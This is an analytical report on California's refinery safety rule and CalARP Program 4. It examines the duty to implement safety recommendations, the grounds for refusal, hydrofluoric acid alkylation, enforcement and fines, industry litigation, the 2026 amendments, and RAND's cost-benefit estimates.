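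Inspection is the strongest alternative to the better steel. In 2009, Chevron's central technology company recommended a single check of every component, which would probably have revealed the thin piece and might have prevented the fire at a much lower cost. But the refinery would have had to keep repeating the checks, and managers would have had to act on the results, which they did not do after 2002. Under the rule, the team would have had to recommend the better steel if it was feasible, even if the team thought thorough inspection would be enough. The refinery would then have used inspection to protect workers until the replacement, not as a reason to postpone it.

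Leak detection would have added little by itself, since people already knew about the leak but had no way to isolate it. Better emergency procedures could have helped more, and the refinery rule now requires them. Before letting employees near a leak, a refinery must isolate the equipment, shut down and depressurise the process, or meet conditions it has set in advance that are at least as safe. The crude unit took hours to shut down, so the pipe might still have burst, but the 19 employees in the vapour cloud would not have needed to be there.

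All of this assumes a more thorough team than Chevron's in 2009, which did its analysis without the company's corrosion specialists. The current rule makes leaving out such specialists less likely, because a damage mechanism review must include people with expertise in how equipment fails. But the hazard control analysis team only has to consult them "as necessary". A team that trusted Chevron's routine measurements could have judged the new alloy unnecessary, recommended more monitoring, and still produced a report with every required section.

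## The duty to implement and the grounds for refusal

When a hazard control analysis team makes a recommendation, the refinery must carry it out, replace it with something at least as good, or show in writing that it has an accepted reason to refuse. This duty is in subsection (x) of the refinery rule, as published by the California Department of Industrial Relations. It also covers recommendations from process hazard analyses, safeguard protection analyses, damage mechanism reviews, incident investigations, and the compliance audits required every three years. For each recommendation it accepts, the refinery must set a completion date and name the person responsible.

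### The three grounds

An employer may reject a recommendation for only three reasons: the analysis behind it contains "material factual errors", it is not relevant to process safety, or it is infeasible. The employer has to "demonstrate in writing" that one of these applies. At Richmond, by contrast, staff who wanted a new pipe had to prove that the old one would fail.

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board gave examples of the grounds for refusal in its 2016 statement of reasons for the rule. A factual error is material if it undermines the basis of the recommendation, such as when a damage mechanism review used inaccurate data about a metal or out-of-date operating conditions. As an example of an irrelevant recommendation, the Board imagined a team proposing to replace a control room's evaporative cooler with central air conditioning. Even this example is debatable,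 because the rule also requires refineries to study how fatigue and physical working conditions affect their staff, and an operator in an overheated control room might respond to an alarm more slowly.

In 2011, Chevron's planners refused to replace the pipe because its measurements looked adequate. They might have cited the factual-error ground for refusal, but the measurements left out the weak piece and so could not have shown that a recommendation to replace the pipe was mistaken.

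The list has no exception for risks the employer considers acceptable. A refinery cannot reject a recommendation just because an accident is unlikely or its existing safeguards seem good enough. It has to persuade the team of this beforehand or argue that the measure is infeasible.

### What counts as feasible

The rule defines a feasible measure as one "capable of being accomplished in a successful manner within a reasonable period of time". Anyone applying this test must consider health, safety, economic, environmental, legal, social and technological factors. The rule does not specify how to weigh these factors or how long a reasonable period is.

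The team uses the feasibility test to decide how far it must go in eliminating and reducing hazards, and the employer can use it again to reject what the team recommends. The employer's grounds for refusal state that "a determination of infeasibility shall not be based solely on cost", but the team's instructions contain no similar limit. A team could therefore decide that a better alloy is too expensive to be feasible and leave it out, although the employer could not reject the same alloy for that reason alone.

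The 2016 statement of reasons is consistent with this division. It described teams as weighing all seven factors, including economic ones, but said the cost of a recommendation was not enough for "the employer" to reject it. A regulator could still argue that the limit should also apply to teams, since otherwise a company could avoid it by bringing up cost before the team makes its recommendation.

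### How much cost can matter

The definition of "feasible" includes economic factors, but cost alone cannot justify refusal. There are at least four ways to reconcile these provisions.

| Possible reading | A refusal it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The employer may not consider cost at all | There is no room on the site for the new equipment | The word "solely" implies that cost can play some part |
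| Cost counts if there is another reason too | The new pipe is expensive, and its alloy is hard to weld in that position | A weak second reason might be enough |
| "Cost" means the price of the work, while "economic factors" are wider | The project would close the refinery and cause a fuel shortage | The wider effects usually result from the price |
| Cost counts in proportion to the safety gained | The project is expensive and would barely reduce the risk | A company can present almost any objection to cost in this way |

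The last reading would make the most difference. Suppose a $5 million project would reduce the expected frequency of a fatal fire from once in 10,000 years to once in 20,000. Over 20 years it would prevent an average of 20 × (0.0001 − 0.00005) = 0.001 fires, at a cost of $5 billion per fire prevented. If the same project reduced the frequency from once in 100 years to once in 200, the cost per fire prevented would be $50 million. The project's price is the same in both cases, so an employer who refused it only in the first could say that the decision did not rest solely on cost.

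California's rule has no threshold like the British test of gross disproportion. The argument also depends on estimated frequencies, which can mislead as much as they would have at Richmond.

The 2016 statement does not choose between these readings. It rules out a refusal that cites only the price, but does not explain what else an employer must show. The second and third readings fit the text best because they give some effect to both "economic" and "solely". The proportional reading is also arguable, since safety is one of the listed factors, but it would nearly restore the acceptable-risk exception that the rule omits. A regulator could prevent this by requiring an employer to identify some practical obstacle besides the price.

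### Replacing one measure with another

An employer can change a recommendation if it demonstrates in writing that the alternative provides "an equivalent or higher order of inherent safety". If the team recommended a safeguard, the employer can choose a different one that protects at least as well.

At Richmond, this would have prevented the planners from promising more inspections or installing leak detectors, however reliable, instead of using the recommended chromium steel.

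A choice between two inherent safety measures is less clear. If the team had recommended steel with 9 per cent chromium, Chevron might have preferred the 5 per cent steel its staff had requested in earlier years. Both are second-order measures, so on a narrow reading the substitute provides an equivalent "order" of safety even if it corrodes faster. The 2016 statement suggests a stricter test, because it says the provision is meant to keep employers from replacing more protective solutions with less protective ones. Under that test, Chevron would have had to show that the cheaper steel offered equivalent protection in that particular pipe.

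The rule compares safeguards by how much protection they provide, not by type. An employer could try to show that a well-designed alarm protects workers as well as a containment wall. But the rule's ranking makes it hard to justify replacing a wall with an alarm, and even harder to justify replacing a wall with training.

The two provisions on refusal and substitution also determine what happens when a safer process has drawbacks. The state's evaluator, Nelmida, argued in 2021 that an employer could deal with such drawbacks by rejecting or changing the team's recommendation. But the employer cannot substitute a lower-ranked measure simply because it would be safer overall. The employer would have to show that the recommended measure is infeasible given its effects on health, safety and the environment. The definition of feasibility allows this argument, although people would ordinarily call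 a measure unwise rather than infeasible if a company could carry it out but it made something else worse.

### Comments from the team

The employer must tell on-site members of the team about every recommendation it rejects or changes, and make the information available to members who work elsewhere. All members can comment, and the employer must keep any written comments with a record of its final decision. This gives the engineer or operator who made the recommendation a chance to point out a mistake in the employer's reasoning.

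The team has no veto, and the rule provides no appeal. The employer does not need Cal/OSHA's approval to refuse, so any official check on its reasons usually comes later, during an inspection or after an accident.

In that respect the rule is weaker than the appeal process the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended to Chevron, but it makes the refinery manager responsible for compliance. It would be harder for that manager than for Chevron's senior managers to claim not to have known that a recommendation was refused.

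### Deadlines and interim safeguards

The time allowed depends on where the recommendation came from and whether the work requires a shutdown.

| Corrective action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Work that does not require a shutdown | 30 months after the analysis or review |
| Work recommended by a compliance audit or an incident investigation | 18 months after the audit or investigation |
| Work that requires a process shutdown | The first regularly scheduled turnaround after the analysis, audit or investigation |

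These categories overlap. If an incident investigation recommends work that needs a shutdown, one provision sets an 18-month limit and another allows the refinery to wait for the next turnaround, which could be years away. The rule does not specify which provision takes priority.

An employer can miss any deadline if it demonstrates in writing that meeting it is infeasible. The 2016 statement gave the example of a refinery that cannot obtain a material before the turnaround in which it planned to install it. It is unclear whether an employer could delay a project purely to save money. The ban on relying solely on cost appears only in the provision on rejecting recommendations, but it refers to "a determination of infeasibility", which is broad enough to cover delays too.

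A refinery that defers the work must still do it as soon as possible and, in the meantime, provide interim safeguards sufficient to protect employees. It must record why it is deferring the work, set a new date, and have a plan for making both available to affected employees and their representatives. Even changing a completion date requires a management of change review, the procedure refineries use before altering their equipment.

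If a hazard could cause a major incident, the employer must give it priority and promptly correct it or install interim safeguards, whatever the ordinary deadline is. For example, a refinery that has 30 months to replace a dangerous pipe must install interim safeguards if it does not replace the pipe promptly.

Interim safeguards could have prevented the Richmond fire. If a team had recommended replacing the pipe just too late for the 2011 turnaround, the ordinary deadline would have been the next turnaround, after the pipe burst in 2012, so the duty to replace it would not have prevented the fire by itself. Chevron would have needed an interim measure that dealt with the actual danger, such as checking the thickness of every component, followed by a prompt repair or shutdown when the check found the thin piece.

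The deadlines also depend on when the analysis finishes. For some hazard control analyses, the rule sets no date and requires only that the refinery act "in a timely manner". State officials added the same phrase to Program 4 to leave enough time for corrective action, according to the 2017 statement of reasons on the CalEPA website. Neither set of rules defines the phrase as a number of days, so a slow analysis delays the start of the 30 months.

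### When a team recommends too little

The duty to implement applies to recommendations, so if a team considers a safer process but does not recommend it, the employer has nothing to reject and does not need to show that the process is infeasible. A company could therefore comply fully with subsection (x) and make few changes.

Leaving a measure out is not necessarily a lawful way to avoid the rule. The team must recommend inherent safety measures to the greatest extent feasible, so an analysis that omits an obviously feasible one is defective. But the employer has to demonstrate an accepted reason for refusing a measure only if the team recommended it. If the team left it out, an inspector who wants to challenge the analysis has to identify the missing measure and argue that it was feasible, and the company will usually know more about its plant than the inspector does.

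The rules on how a team works make an undemanding analysis harder to produce. The team must list options and search public information, which leaves evidence for an inspector and gives employees on the team something to cite if the engineers dismiss an option too quickly. However, the right to comment on the employer's decision covers only recommendations that the employer changes or rejects. A team member who thinks the team recommended too little has no equivalent right to a recorded response.

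A damage mechanism review may also produce a recommendation about the same hazard. The review must determine whether a pipe's material resists the ways it could deteriorate, and its report must include recommendations for preventing damage. Those recommendations are binding in the same way as those of a hazard control analysis. At Richmond, a competent review might have recommended better steel even if the hazard control team had not.

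Some duties do not depend on a team. The refinery must correct equipment deficiencies and ensure that its equipment is made of the proper materials. If an employee reports a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone, the employer must promptly respond and correct it. An inspector worried about a corroding pipe could report it this way without waiting for the next analysis. But a duty to correct a hazard is less specific than a duty to implement a particular recommendation, so the employer might respond with another inspection when the employee wanted a new pipe.

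The oil industry's lawsuits suggest that much of what an employer must implement depends on the earlier stages. In their *Settlement Agreement* (2024), the Western States Petroleum Association and the state agencies agreed on proposed amendments to the rule's scope, employee participation and the analysis itself. The amendments would not have changed the three grounds for refusal, the limit on cost arguments or the deadlines. But if a team had recommended fewer inherent safety measures, the employer would have had less to implement under the same duty.

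One rejected amendment would have required teams to explain in writing why they did not recommend a measure, which would have made weak analyses easier to detect. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board called this explanation "critical" to transparency and accountability in its 2025 statement of reasons. The duty would have applied only to measures that the team had found in its search of public information.

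The dispute may continue after the Board's decision, because the *Settlement Agreement* allows the Association to sue again if the state does not adopt the agreed text. The agreement also pauses the time limit for reviving the Association's 2019 claims until September 2028.

### The wording of CalARP Program 4

Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, Program 4 requires a team to explain its reasons for each measure it analysed but did not recommend, including measures it thought of itself. The refinery rule has no such requirement, but refineries must comply with both sets of rules, so they should now be producing these explanations anyway. The explanations would show whether a team dismissed a measure because of its cost. The refinery rule does not allow an employer to dismiss a measure for that reason alone.

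The two sets of instructions to teams are otherwise similar, and both now list the same five levels in order. Program 4 previously called for recommendations on safeguards only "if necessary", but the 2026 amendments removed that qualification, which the refinery rule does not have. Program 4 also calls for teams to work "in an iterative manner" and to consider combinations of measures where appropriate. This could help when no single measure is enough, for example when a refinery can store less of a chemical but still needs a barrier around what remains.

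The first draft of the original Program 4 required a damage mechanism review before any major change that "will" introduce a new way for equipment to deteriorate. Regulators changed "will" to "may" because a company could otherwise avoid the review by asserting that it did not believe the change would have that effect, according to the 2017 statement published by CalEPA. A company could similarly avoid having to adopt a safer process if its team judges the process infeasible. The new requirement to explain that judgement is a milder remedy than the earlier change in wording.

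### Hydrofluoric acid at Torrance and Wilmington

The hardest test of the duty is whether it can make a refinery replace a major part of its process. Alkylation units use a strong acid as a catalyst to combine small hydrocarbon molecules into a high-octane ingredient of petrol. Two refineries in the Los Angeles area, PBF Energy's at Torrance and Valero's at Wilmington, use hydrofluoric acid. It boils at about 67°F (19.5°C), so a leak can produce a toxic cloud that drifts close to the ground. Both refineries add a chemical that makes the acid less volatile, but residents and the companies disagree about how much protection the additive would give in a large release.

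The companies could use at least three other kinds of catalyst.

| Alternative | Effect on the hazard | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfuric acid | It does not form a comparable toxic cloud, but it can cause severe burns | The process consumes far more acid, which the refinery must regenerate or transport |
| Ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at low temperatures | It hardly evaporates | Refineries have less experience with it, although Chevron began using it at Salt Lake City in 2021 |
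| Solid catalyst | There is no liquid acid to leak | It has a short commercial record, which began in China in 2015 |

All three would leave the flammable hydrocarbons in place. But each would be a first-order measure for the hazard of a hydrofluoric acid cloud, because it would remove the acid. The additive that the refineries already use is a form of moderation, so it is at most a second-order measure, and the team must still consider elimination first.

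Other California refineries have used sulfuric acid for decades, so it is the easiest alternative to defend as technically feasible, and a team could not leave it out of the analysis. But switching to it would cost money and could also create new dangers for workers. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board used this switch in 2016 as an example of how an inherently safer process can do that. It wrote that sulfuric acid "may be preferred", but that the refinery would need to study the tasks involved and provide procedures and protective equipment. The Board treated these dangers as manageable, which suggests that they would not normally make the change infeasible.

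The cost is more contentious because refiners and campaigners have disagreed about how much of an existing unit a refinery could reuse. If a team recommended sulfuric acid, the company could not refuse merely because the new unit was expensive. It could argue that the site had no room for the unit, or that extra deliveries of acid would endanger people along the route. It might also argue that the expense would force the refinery to close and reduce the state's fuel supply. Whether that last argument counts depends on whether "economic factors" include more than cost. A company making it would at least need evidence about the refinery's finances and the fuel market, not just an estimate of construction costs.

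The other grounds for refusal would help the company little. Hydrofluoric acid is relevant to process safety, and a factual error would justify refusal only if it undermined the case for replacing the acid. The company could not substitute water sprays, detectors or barriers for a new catalyst, because these are safeguards. If construction took longer than the rule allows, the company would have grounds for delay, with interim safeguards until the new unit was ready. A long construction period might justify outright refusal only if it exceeded the "reasonable period of time" in the definition of feasibility.

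The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, considered a more direct approach in its proposed Rule 1410 for refineries that use hydrofluoric acid. Its file on the proposal includes slides about the new state rule by Cal/OSHA (2017), so the district knew that refineries would soon have a separate duty to look for alternatives. In 2019 it abandoned the proposal and accepted commitments from the two refineries to add further safety measures around the acid. Under the state rule, an employer could not substitute such measures for a recommendation to eliminate the acid. That restriction applies only if a team makes the recommendation, whereas the district could have required both refineries to phase out the acid.

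Both refineries should have completed hazard control analyses of their alkylation units by October 2022. Residents cannot easily find out what the teams recommended. Ian Patton, a volunteer with the Torrance Refinery Action Alliance, complained to CalEPA in 2025 that Program 4 makes public only the reports on new processes, units and facilities. Reports on ageing plants such as Torrance's therefore remain private. CalEPA replied that his complaint was outside the scope of the amendments it was considering.

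A refinery could therefore have kept hydrofluoric acid for different reasons. The team may have recommended a new catalyst and the company may have rejected it as infeasible, in which case there should be a written demonstration and a record of the team's comments. Or the team may have decided that no alternative was feasible, perhaps because of the cost, so the company had nothing to reject. In the next round of analyses, due by October 2027, the amended Program 4 will require teams to write down why they did not recommend an alternative, but Patton and his neighbours will still have no right to read the explanation.

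## How the rule has been carried out and enforced

Refineries can reject a recommendation without approval, so the duty to implement recommendations depends heavily on inspectors. The fines on record are small. Most of the evidence about what hazard control analyses have achieved is in documents that only refineries, their employees and inspectors can see.

### The inspectors

Cal/OSHA's specialised process safety office in Concord issued the *Citation and Notification of Penalty* (2013) for the Richmond fire. About 1,500 facilities fall under California's process safety standards. Eleven of them were oil refineries when the state's Standards Board published its *Notice of Proposed Action* in November 2025. Program 4 inspectors work for local bodies such as Contra Costa County's health department, the Los Angeles fire department and Kern County's public health department.

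Contra Costa's health department described one of its checks to CalEPA in 2025. When a refinery had altered a process, auditors looked in the process hazard analysis for a new accident scenario or a higher risk ranking. If they found either, the alteration was a major change and the refinery needed a hazard control analysis. Inspectors can use this check to find a missing analysis, but not to judge whether a team was right to dismiss a safer process, which takes detailed engineering knowledge of the plant.

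Inspectors may not always read the analyses. Refineries have to give them to Cal/OSHA only on request. Ian Patton, the Torrance campaigner who complained about secrecy, also told CalEPA that his group had evidence that local inspectors were not reviewing the analyses. The agency's reply did not address that claim.

Some inspections begin with an accident or a complaint. *CHEVRON U.S.A., INC*, a summary of federal records, dates the latest inspection of Chevron's El Segundo refinery to 2 October 2025, the day of a large fire there. Of three inspections recorded at the Martinez refinery's address in March 2026, two followed complaints. Complaints may be especially important for hazard control analyses, because employees have a right to see these documents and neighbours generally do not. A worker on the team that did the analysis is therefore the person most likely to tell an inspector that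 it left out a safer process.

### Citations and fines

The U.S. Department of Labor's enforcement database, which includes cases brought by state agencies, lists 167 citations under section 5189.1 from 2018 to mid-April 2026.

| Year | Citations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19 | $66,601 |
| 2019 | 12 | $38,395 |
| 2020 | 21 | $234,535 |
| 2021 | 5 | $13,565 |
| 2022 | 19 | $34,740 |
| 2023 | 17 | $23,805 |
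| 2024 | 23 | $75,670 |
| 2025 | 33 | $145,140 |
| 2026, to mid-April | 18 | $126,860 |
| Total | 167 | $759,311 |

The average penalty is about $4,500. The penalties total less than the nearly $1 million Cal/OSHA proposed for the Richmond fire alone, under the old standard. That was the largest fine in the agency's history, and Chevron immediately said it would appeal, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Cal/OSHA poses record fine for fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery* (2013). The comparison is rough because the amounts in the database can change after an appeal or settlement.

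Fines of this size are unlikely to persuade a company to replace expensive equipment. A refinery that refused a $5 million project without a valid reason would save about a thousand times the average penalty. A citation also requires the employer to correct the violation, which can cost much more than the fine, but an inspector has to recognise that the refusal was unjustified before issuing one.

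Penalties vary widely between companies. The database lists 17 citations and $135,930 in penalties for Chevron, but 17 citations and only $12,425 for Torrance. Valero's Wilmington refinery had 15 citations and $11,365 in penalties. Torrance and Wilmington are the two refineries that still use hydrofluoric acid, so they face the most expensive decision about whether to eliminate a hazard. Their penalties averaged about $750 per citation, which suggests that most of their citations were for minor violations or that the companies got the amounts reduced.

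These totals do not separate citations for poor hazard control analyses or neglected recommendations from those for maintenance, training and paperwork. Even a separate count would be hard to interpret, because few citations for poor analyses could mean either that refineries do the analyses well or that inspectors seldom examine them closely.

The cases that reporters have covered in detail mostly concern how people did a particular job. After a contractor's employee died at a Valero refinery, Cal/OSHA proposed $1.75 million in fines against several companies. It found that one of them should have tested conditions in the area before letting him enter, and that a faulty welding torch should have been repaired or moved. KQED's *Marathon's Martinez Refinery Hit With State Fines Over Fire That Burned Worker* describes a similar failure. In November 2023 a furnace overheated at Marathon's plant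 in Martinez, and the company sent a worker, Jerome Serrano, to turn off part of it. A steel tube carrying hydrogen and hot diesel burst and critically injured him. Cal/OSHA fined Marathon $188,000 for nine violations, including failing to remove employees from the danger immediately.

The Valero fines alone were more than twice the database's total for section 5189.1. Most of that money must therefore have been for violations of other safety regulations, unless the companies later won large reductions. Cal/OSHA can impose substantial fines after a death or serious injury, but these cases provide little evidence of whether it penalises companies for refusing safer designs.

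### Plants outside the rule

Marathon's case also exposed a gap in coverage. Its Martinez plant makes fuel from renewable feedstocks instead of crude oil, so it fell under the older section 5189. The fuel is still flammable, and the process still uses hydrogen at high temperatures. The Standards Board's *Petition 601 Adopted Decision* describes a union's petition asking the state to extend the refinery rule to such plants. The union argued that section 5189 had not been updated since 1992 and gave workers at Martinez too little protection.

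The legislature expanded its definition of "refinery" in 2024 to include plants that make biofuel. Cal/OSHA's *Inclusion of Renewable Refineries in Section 5189.1* (2025) is a discussion draft that would update the regulation to match. Gross (2026), in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations*, reported that the state had since fined Marathon for not properly training all the people who replaced locked-out workers at the plant.

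### After the 2025 fires

Martinez's second refinery, owned by PBF Energy, had a fire in February 2025. The database lists 33 citations for that year, the most in any year so far, but they cover the whole state, and the database does not show how many followed the fire. In May 2025, Representatives Mark DeSaulnier and John Garamendi told CalEPA that violations and accidents at refineries near the border of their districts had reached an unacceptable level.

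Records for El Segundo do not make clear whether Chevron has been penalized for the October fire. *OSHA Violations in EL SEGUNDO, California*, which covers the period to 15 January 2026, lists $175,355 in penalties against Chevron U.S.A. over 24 inspections. *CHEVRON U.S.A., INC* lists $260,050 for the same number of inspections but does not date its total. The $84,695 difference could come from citations for the fire or from a change to an older penalty. Citations in early 2026 would fit the usual pace, since Cal/OSHA took almost six months to cite Chevron after the Richmond fire.

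Chevron began its own investigation of the El Segundo fire the next day. The fire was almost certainly a major incident, in which case the refinery rule requires a hazard control analysis of each recommendation from that investigation. The same applies to PBF's investigation at Martinez. These analyses would be a good test of the rule, because each company would have to consider eliminating a hazard that had just caused a fire.

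### What Contra Costa's officials have seen

Contra Costa's health department, which has long experience inspecting refineries, told CalEPA in 2025 that a refinery had emailed a single union representative on their day off to invite them to a meeting that same day. The department also said that some invitations arrived five minutes before the meeting began. When managers knew that certain employees opposed a change, they had sometimes waited to hold the review until those employees were off shift or away from the refinery.

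The department did not name the refineries or say how often this happened. But the examples show that a company can hold the required meeting and still exclude the people most likely to object. An operator who knows that a valve sticks, or that crews routinely bypass an alarm, may never get to tell the team. The team's report could still look complete to an inspector who did not know who was missing.

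The department asked for at least 72 hours' notice of a safety review, except in emergencies. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also wanted a minimum number of days' notice. CalEPA refused to set a notice period for Program 4, saying that circumstances differ and refineries need flexibility. It expected each refinery to address notice in its participation plan.

Contra Costa's comments don't count the analyses that refineries have completed, the safer processes they have adopted or the recommendations they have rejected. The Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action* says that refineries "have come into compliance" with the rule, but gives no such figures either. This may mean only that each refinery has the required programmes. To judge how refineries have carried out the duty to implement, an outsider would need to know what the teams recommended and what happened to each recommendation.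 Refineries must keep this information, so a regulator could collect it and publish totals without revealing trade secrets.

The county has been more open about accidents. It hired the consultancy JEM Advisors to investigate the fire at PBF's Martinez refinery. The title page of its report, *Independent Incident Investigation/Root Cause Analysis* (2025), lists revisions made in response to a county oversight committee and a public hearing, so residents could comment on the investigation before it was final.

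### The industry's lawsuits

The Western States Petroleum Association filed two lawsuits against the rules on 9 July 2019. In state court, it argued that the refinery rule conflicted with the laws that authorised it, was not reasonably necessary and was too unclear. In federal court, it argued that the National Labor Relations Act, which governs collective bargaining between employers and unions, overrode the rule.

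The Association later explained the federal argument to CalEPA when addressing the matching provisions of Program 4. Employers must bargain with unions over working conditions, including safety. According to the Association, states cannot regulate matters that federal law leaves to bargaining. California's rules gave union representatives rights they had not won through negotiation and threatened to penalize employers who did not cooperate. The Association therefore considered the whole employee participation requirement invalid.

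This claim is very broad. Federal law already requires some employee participation, since the process safety standard obliges employers to consult employees and their representatives. The Association had a better case against the provision that lets a union choose who takes part, because that goes further than consultation. No court decided the question. The parties settled, and both lawsuits ended in September 2024, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

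The United Steelworkers, which had intervened in the litigation to defend the rules, told CalEPA that it refused to sign the settlement. The union said the state had negotiated it behind closed doors without workers or residents. Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* also described an agreement reached in private. The settlement required the agencies to propose amendments with agreed wording, but a coalition of environmental groups pointed out that it did not require them to adopt the amendments.

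### The dispute over the amendments

Many of the proposed amendments concerned who takes part in an analysis, which changes require one and how the team chooses between measures. Another would have exempted hazardous material in amounts below 55 gallons of a liquid, 500 pounds of a solid or 200 cubic feet of a gas, or below the threshold in the state's list of regulated substances if that was lower. The refinery rule has no minimum quantity.

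The Association argued that without a threshold, refineries had to run elaborate safety programmes for trivial amounts of material. It also argued that the statute behind CalARP covers only regulated substances above set quantities. That argument does not directly apply to the refinery rule, which rests on different sections of state law. The BlueGreen Alliance replied that companies had used thresholds in the past to ignore real dangers. CalEPA thought the exemption would make little difference, because a small container still counts as part of a process if an accident in either could affect the other.

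The Association also objected to the required search for safety measures. It said that the duty to consider anything other refineries had "achieved in practice" could require a worldwide search, and that any government agency could in effect amend the rule by recommending a safeguard in a report. The second complaint overstates the effect, since a team must analyse such a safeguard but need not recommend it if it is infeasible. Still, an agency's report could lead to an expensive project if the safeguard proved to be a feasible way to eliminate a hazard.

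The Association had some support from safety officials on this point. Contra Costa's health department said the information was hard to obtain and of little value, because a measure that worked at one refinery might not work at another. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board preferred to keep the list as examples of what a team could include. Both opposed other parts of the package.

Critics objected mainly to the narrower definition of a major change, which depends on safe operating limits. Contra Costa's officials pointed out that some refinery vessels are more than 100 feet tall. A company could install one without an analysis if the operating limits stayed the same, even though the best time to look for a safer design is before installation. The Chemical Safety Board warned that hazards could go unexamined until they caused a catastrophe.

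The officials thought the definition might also be too broad in places. A temporary clamp on a leaking pipe, or a modified pump, could count as a major change if it pushed pressure or flow beyond a limit. A refinery that had never documented its limits might also claim it had not exceeded any. CalEPA answered that other provisions already require refineries to establish safe limits. A refinery without them would therefore be violating those provisions, but an inspector would still have to discover that the limits were missing.

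The BlueGreen Alliance was less worried about this definition. One of its representatives told CalEPA that the new wording could be a useful clarification if the state kept the existing definition of hazardous materials. The Alliance objected more strongly to the requirement that employee representatives be "qualified for the task". It feared that an employer could use the phrase to exclude someone who took a strong stand on safety. The Chemical Safety Board also asked what "qualified" meant, and argued that a union expert from outside the refinery could contribute experience from many plants.

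Opponents generally said the package weakened the rule, while the agencies called it a clarification. In line with the agencies' view, the Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action* estimated that each refinery would spend about $1,930 to rewrite procedures and training materials, and counted no savings from fewer or simpler analyses. But the Association had told CalEPA that the narrower definition would spare refineries "much more onerous safety reviews" for smaller changes. If the Association was right, the amendments would have reduced the work the rule requires.

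### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The two agencies reached opposite decisions. CalEPA adopted its amendments to Program 4 after 115 days of public comment and two hearings. It made one significant alteration, limiting the new definition of a major change to refineries, because Kern County's public health department had warned that the definition would affect other kinds of plant. Other plants under CalARP therefore keep the broader definition, even though the state created Program 4 to be stricter with refineries.

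The Standards Board held a hearing in January 2026 on its proposed amendments to the refinery rule and scheduled the final vote for 17 September (*Agenda*, 2026). Occupational Health & Safety reported that the Board unanimously rejected the amendments. The 2017 text therefore remains in force alongside the amended Program 4.

| Subject | Refinery rule | Program 4 since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quantity of hazardous material | None | 55 gallons of liquid, 500 pounds of solid or 200 cubic feet of gas, or less for some substances |
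| New equipment that stays within safe operating limits | A major change, unless it is a like-for-like replacement | Not a major change |
| Union representatives | Can include officials from outside the refinery | Must be on site and qualified for the task |
| "Effective participation" by employees | Not defined | Advance notice, and consideration of what participants say |
| Search of public information | Must include measures that refineries already use or agencies recommend | Must cover relevant information, without a list of what to include |
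| Measures the team does not recommend | No duty to explain | The team must explain |

Refineries must still meet the stricter requirement on each subject, so the difference matters mainly for enforcement. If a refinery installs a large new vessel without a hazard control analysis, Cal/OSHA can cite it, but a local inspector may no longer be able to. This leaves more of the enforcement to Cal/OSHA.

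Senate Bill 966 would have put worker participation and the right to refuse dangerous work into statute. Nick Plurkowski, a leader of a Bay Area branch of the United Steelworkers, told CalMatters it was revealing that his industry needed a regulation for the right to refuse. The State Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file on 31 August, before the final vote (CalMatters, *SB 966*, 2026).

The settlement allows the Association to sue again. The Board's September *Agenda* (2026) still listed both 2019 lawsuits under pending litigation, two years after their dismissal. Gruenberg reported that after the vote, the BlueGreen Alliance urged the state's Attorney General, whose office had helped negotiate the settlement, to defend the rule.

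## What the rule has cost and whether refineries are safer

When California drafted the refinery rule, nobody knew how many accidents it would prevent, so the state commissioned the RAND Corporation to estimate its cost and how much safer refineries would have to become to justify it. *Cost–Benefit Analysis of Proposed California Oil and Gas Refinery Regulations* (Gonzales, Gulden and colleagues, 2016) puts the cost at about $58 million a year for the whole industry. It estimates that the rule would pay for itself if it cut the risk of the most expensive accidents by 7.3 per cent.

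### What refiners expected to pay

RAND's researchers met each of the state's 12 refiners for an hour or two, then gave them about two weeks to answer a detailed questionnaire. The researchers asked for the extra cost of the new rule separately from what refineries already spent on safety. They largely took the answers at face value, because they lacked the data to build their own estimate. They acknowledged that an industry might exaggerate the cost of a regulation it would have to follow.

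Hazard control analysis was the largest item, at $12.7 million a year, followed by damage mechanism reviews at $12.3 million. RAND's breakdown does not list new equipment separately, although buying it could easily be the most expensive result of an analysis.

Ten of the 12 estimates were between $9 and $37 a year per barrel of daily capacity. The other two were $90 and $187. Most of the variation came from how companies interpreted the draft, since some expected minor changes and others a complete overhaul. RAND applied the second-lowest and second-highest figures to the whole industry, which gave a range of $20 million to $183 million a year. If refiners passed the full cost on to drivers, petrol would cost 0.14 to 1.3 cents more per gallon.

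One company with two refineries expected to pay far more, an extra $300 million a year for the first five years. It thought it would have to install every technically feasible safeguard that its safeguard protection analyses recommended, regardless of cost. RAND left this estimate out of its total because it believed the other companies had read the draft correctly.

### The break-even calculation

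Three refinery accidents since 1999 had cost California much more than any others. RAND estimated that the economy lost $4.1 billion from a fire that killed four workers at Tosco's Avon refinery in 1999, $1.7 billion from the Richmond fire and $6.9 billion from the Torrance explosion. Most of the loss came from higher fuel prices. California requires its own blend of petrol, so suppliers elsewhere cannot quickly replace the petrol from a refinery that shuts down. After the Torrance explosion, petrol prices rose by about 40 cents a gallon, which cost drivers nearly $2.4 billion in six months.

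The three accidents cost $12.7 billion over 16 years, or about $794 million a year, which matches RAND's rounded figure of $800 million. The rule costs $58 million a year, so it must reduce risk by 7.3 per cent to break even (58 ÷ 794). The table shows how this percentage changes with the two estimates.

| Expected annual loss from accidents | Reduction needed if the rule costs $20 million a year | If it costs $58 million | If it costs $183 million |
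|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10.0% | 29.0% | 91.7% |
| $400 million | 5.0% | 14.5% | 45.9% |
| $800 million | 2.5% | 7.3% | 22.9% |
| $1.6 billion | 1.3% | 3.6% | 11.5% |

The Torrance explosion accounts for more than half of the total loss. Without it, the average would be about $363 million a year, and the rule would have to reduce risk by 16 per cent. But RAND's other choices were cautious. It counted only six months of the Torrance shutdown, which press reports suggested could last a year, and it put no monetary value on the lives the rule might save. It also assumed that the rule would make accidents rarer but no less severe, although storing less of a hazardous chemical can limit the damage from an accident.

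RAND's figures also help explain why refiners might spend too little on safety if left to themselves. The three accidents cost the companies responsible an average of at least $220 million, about 5 per cent of the average loss to the state's economy. Other refiners gained from the Torrance explosion because they could sell their petrol at the higher price.

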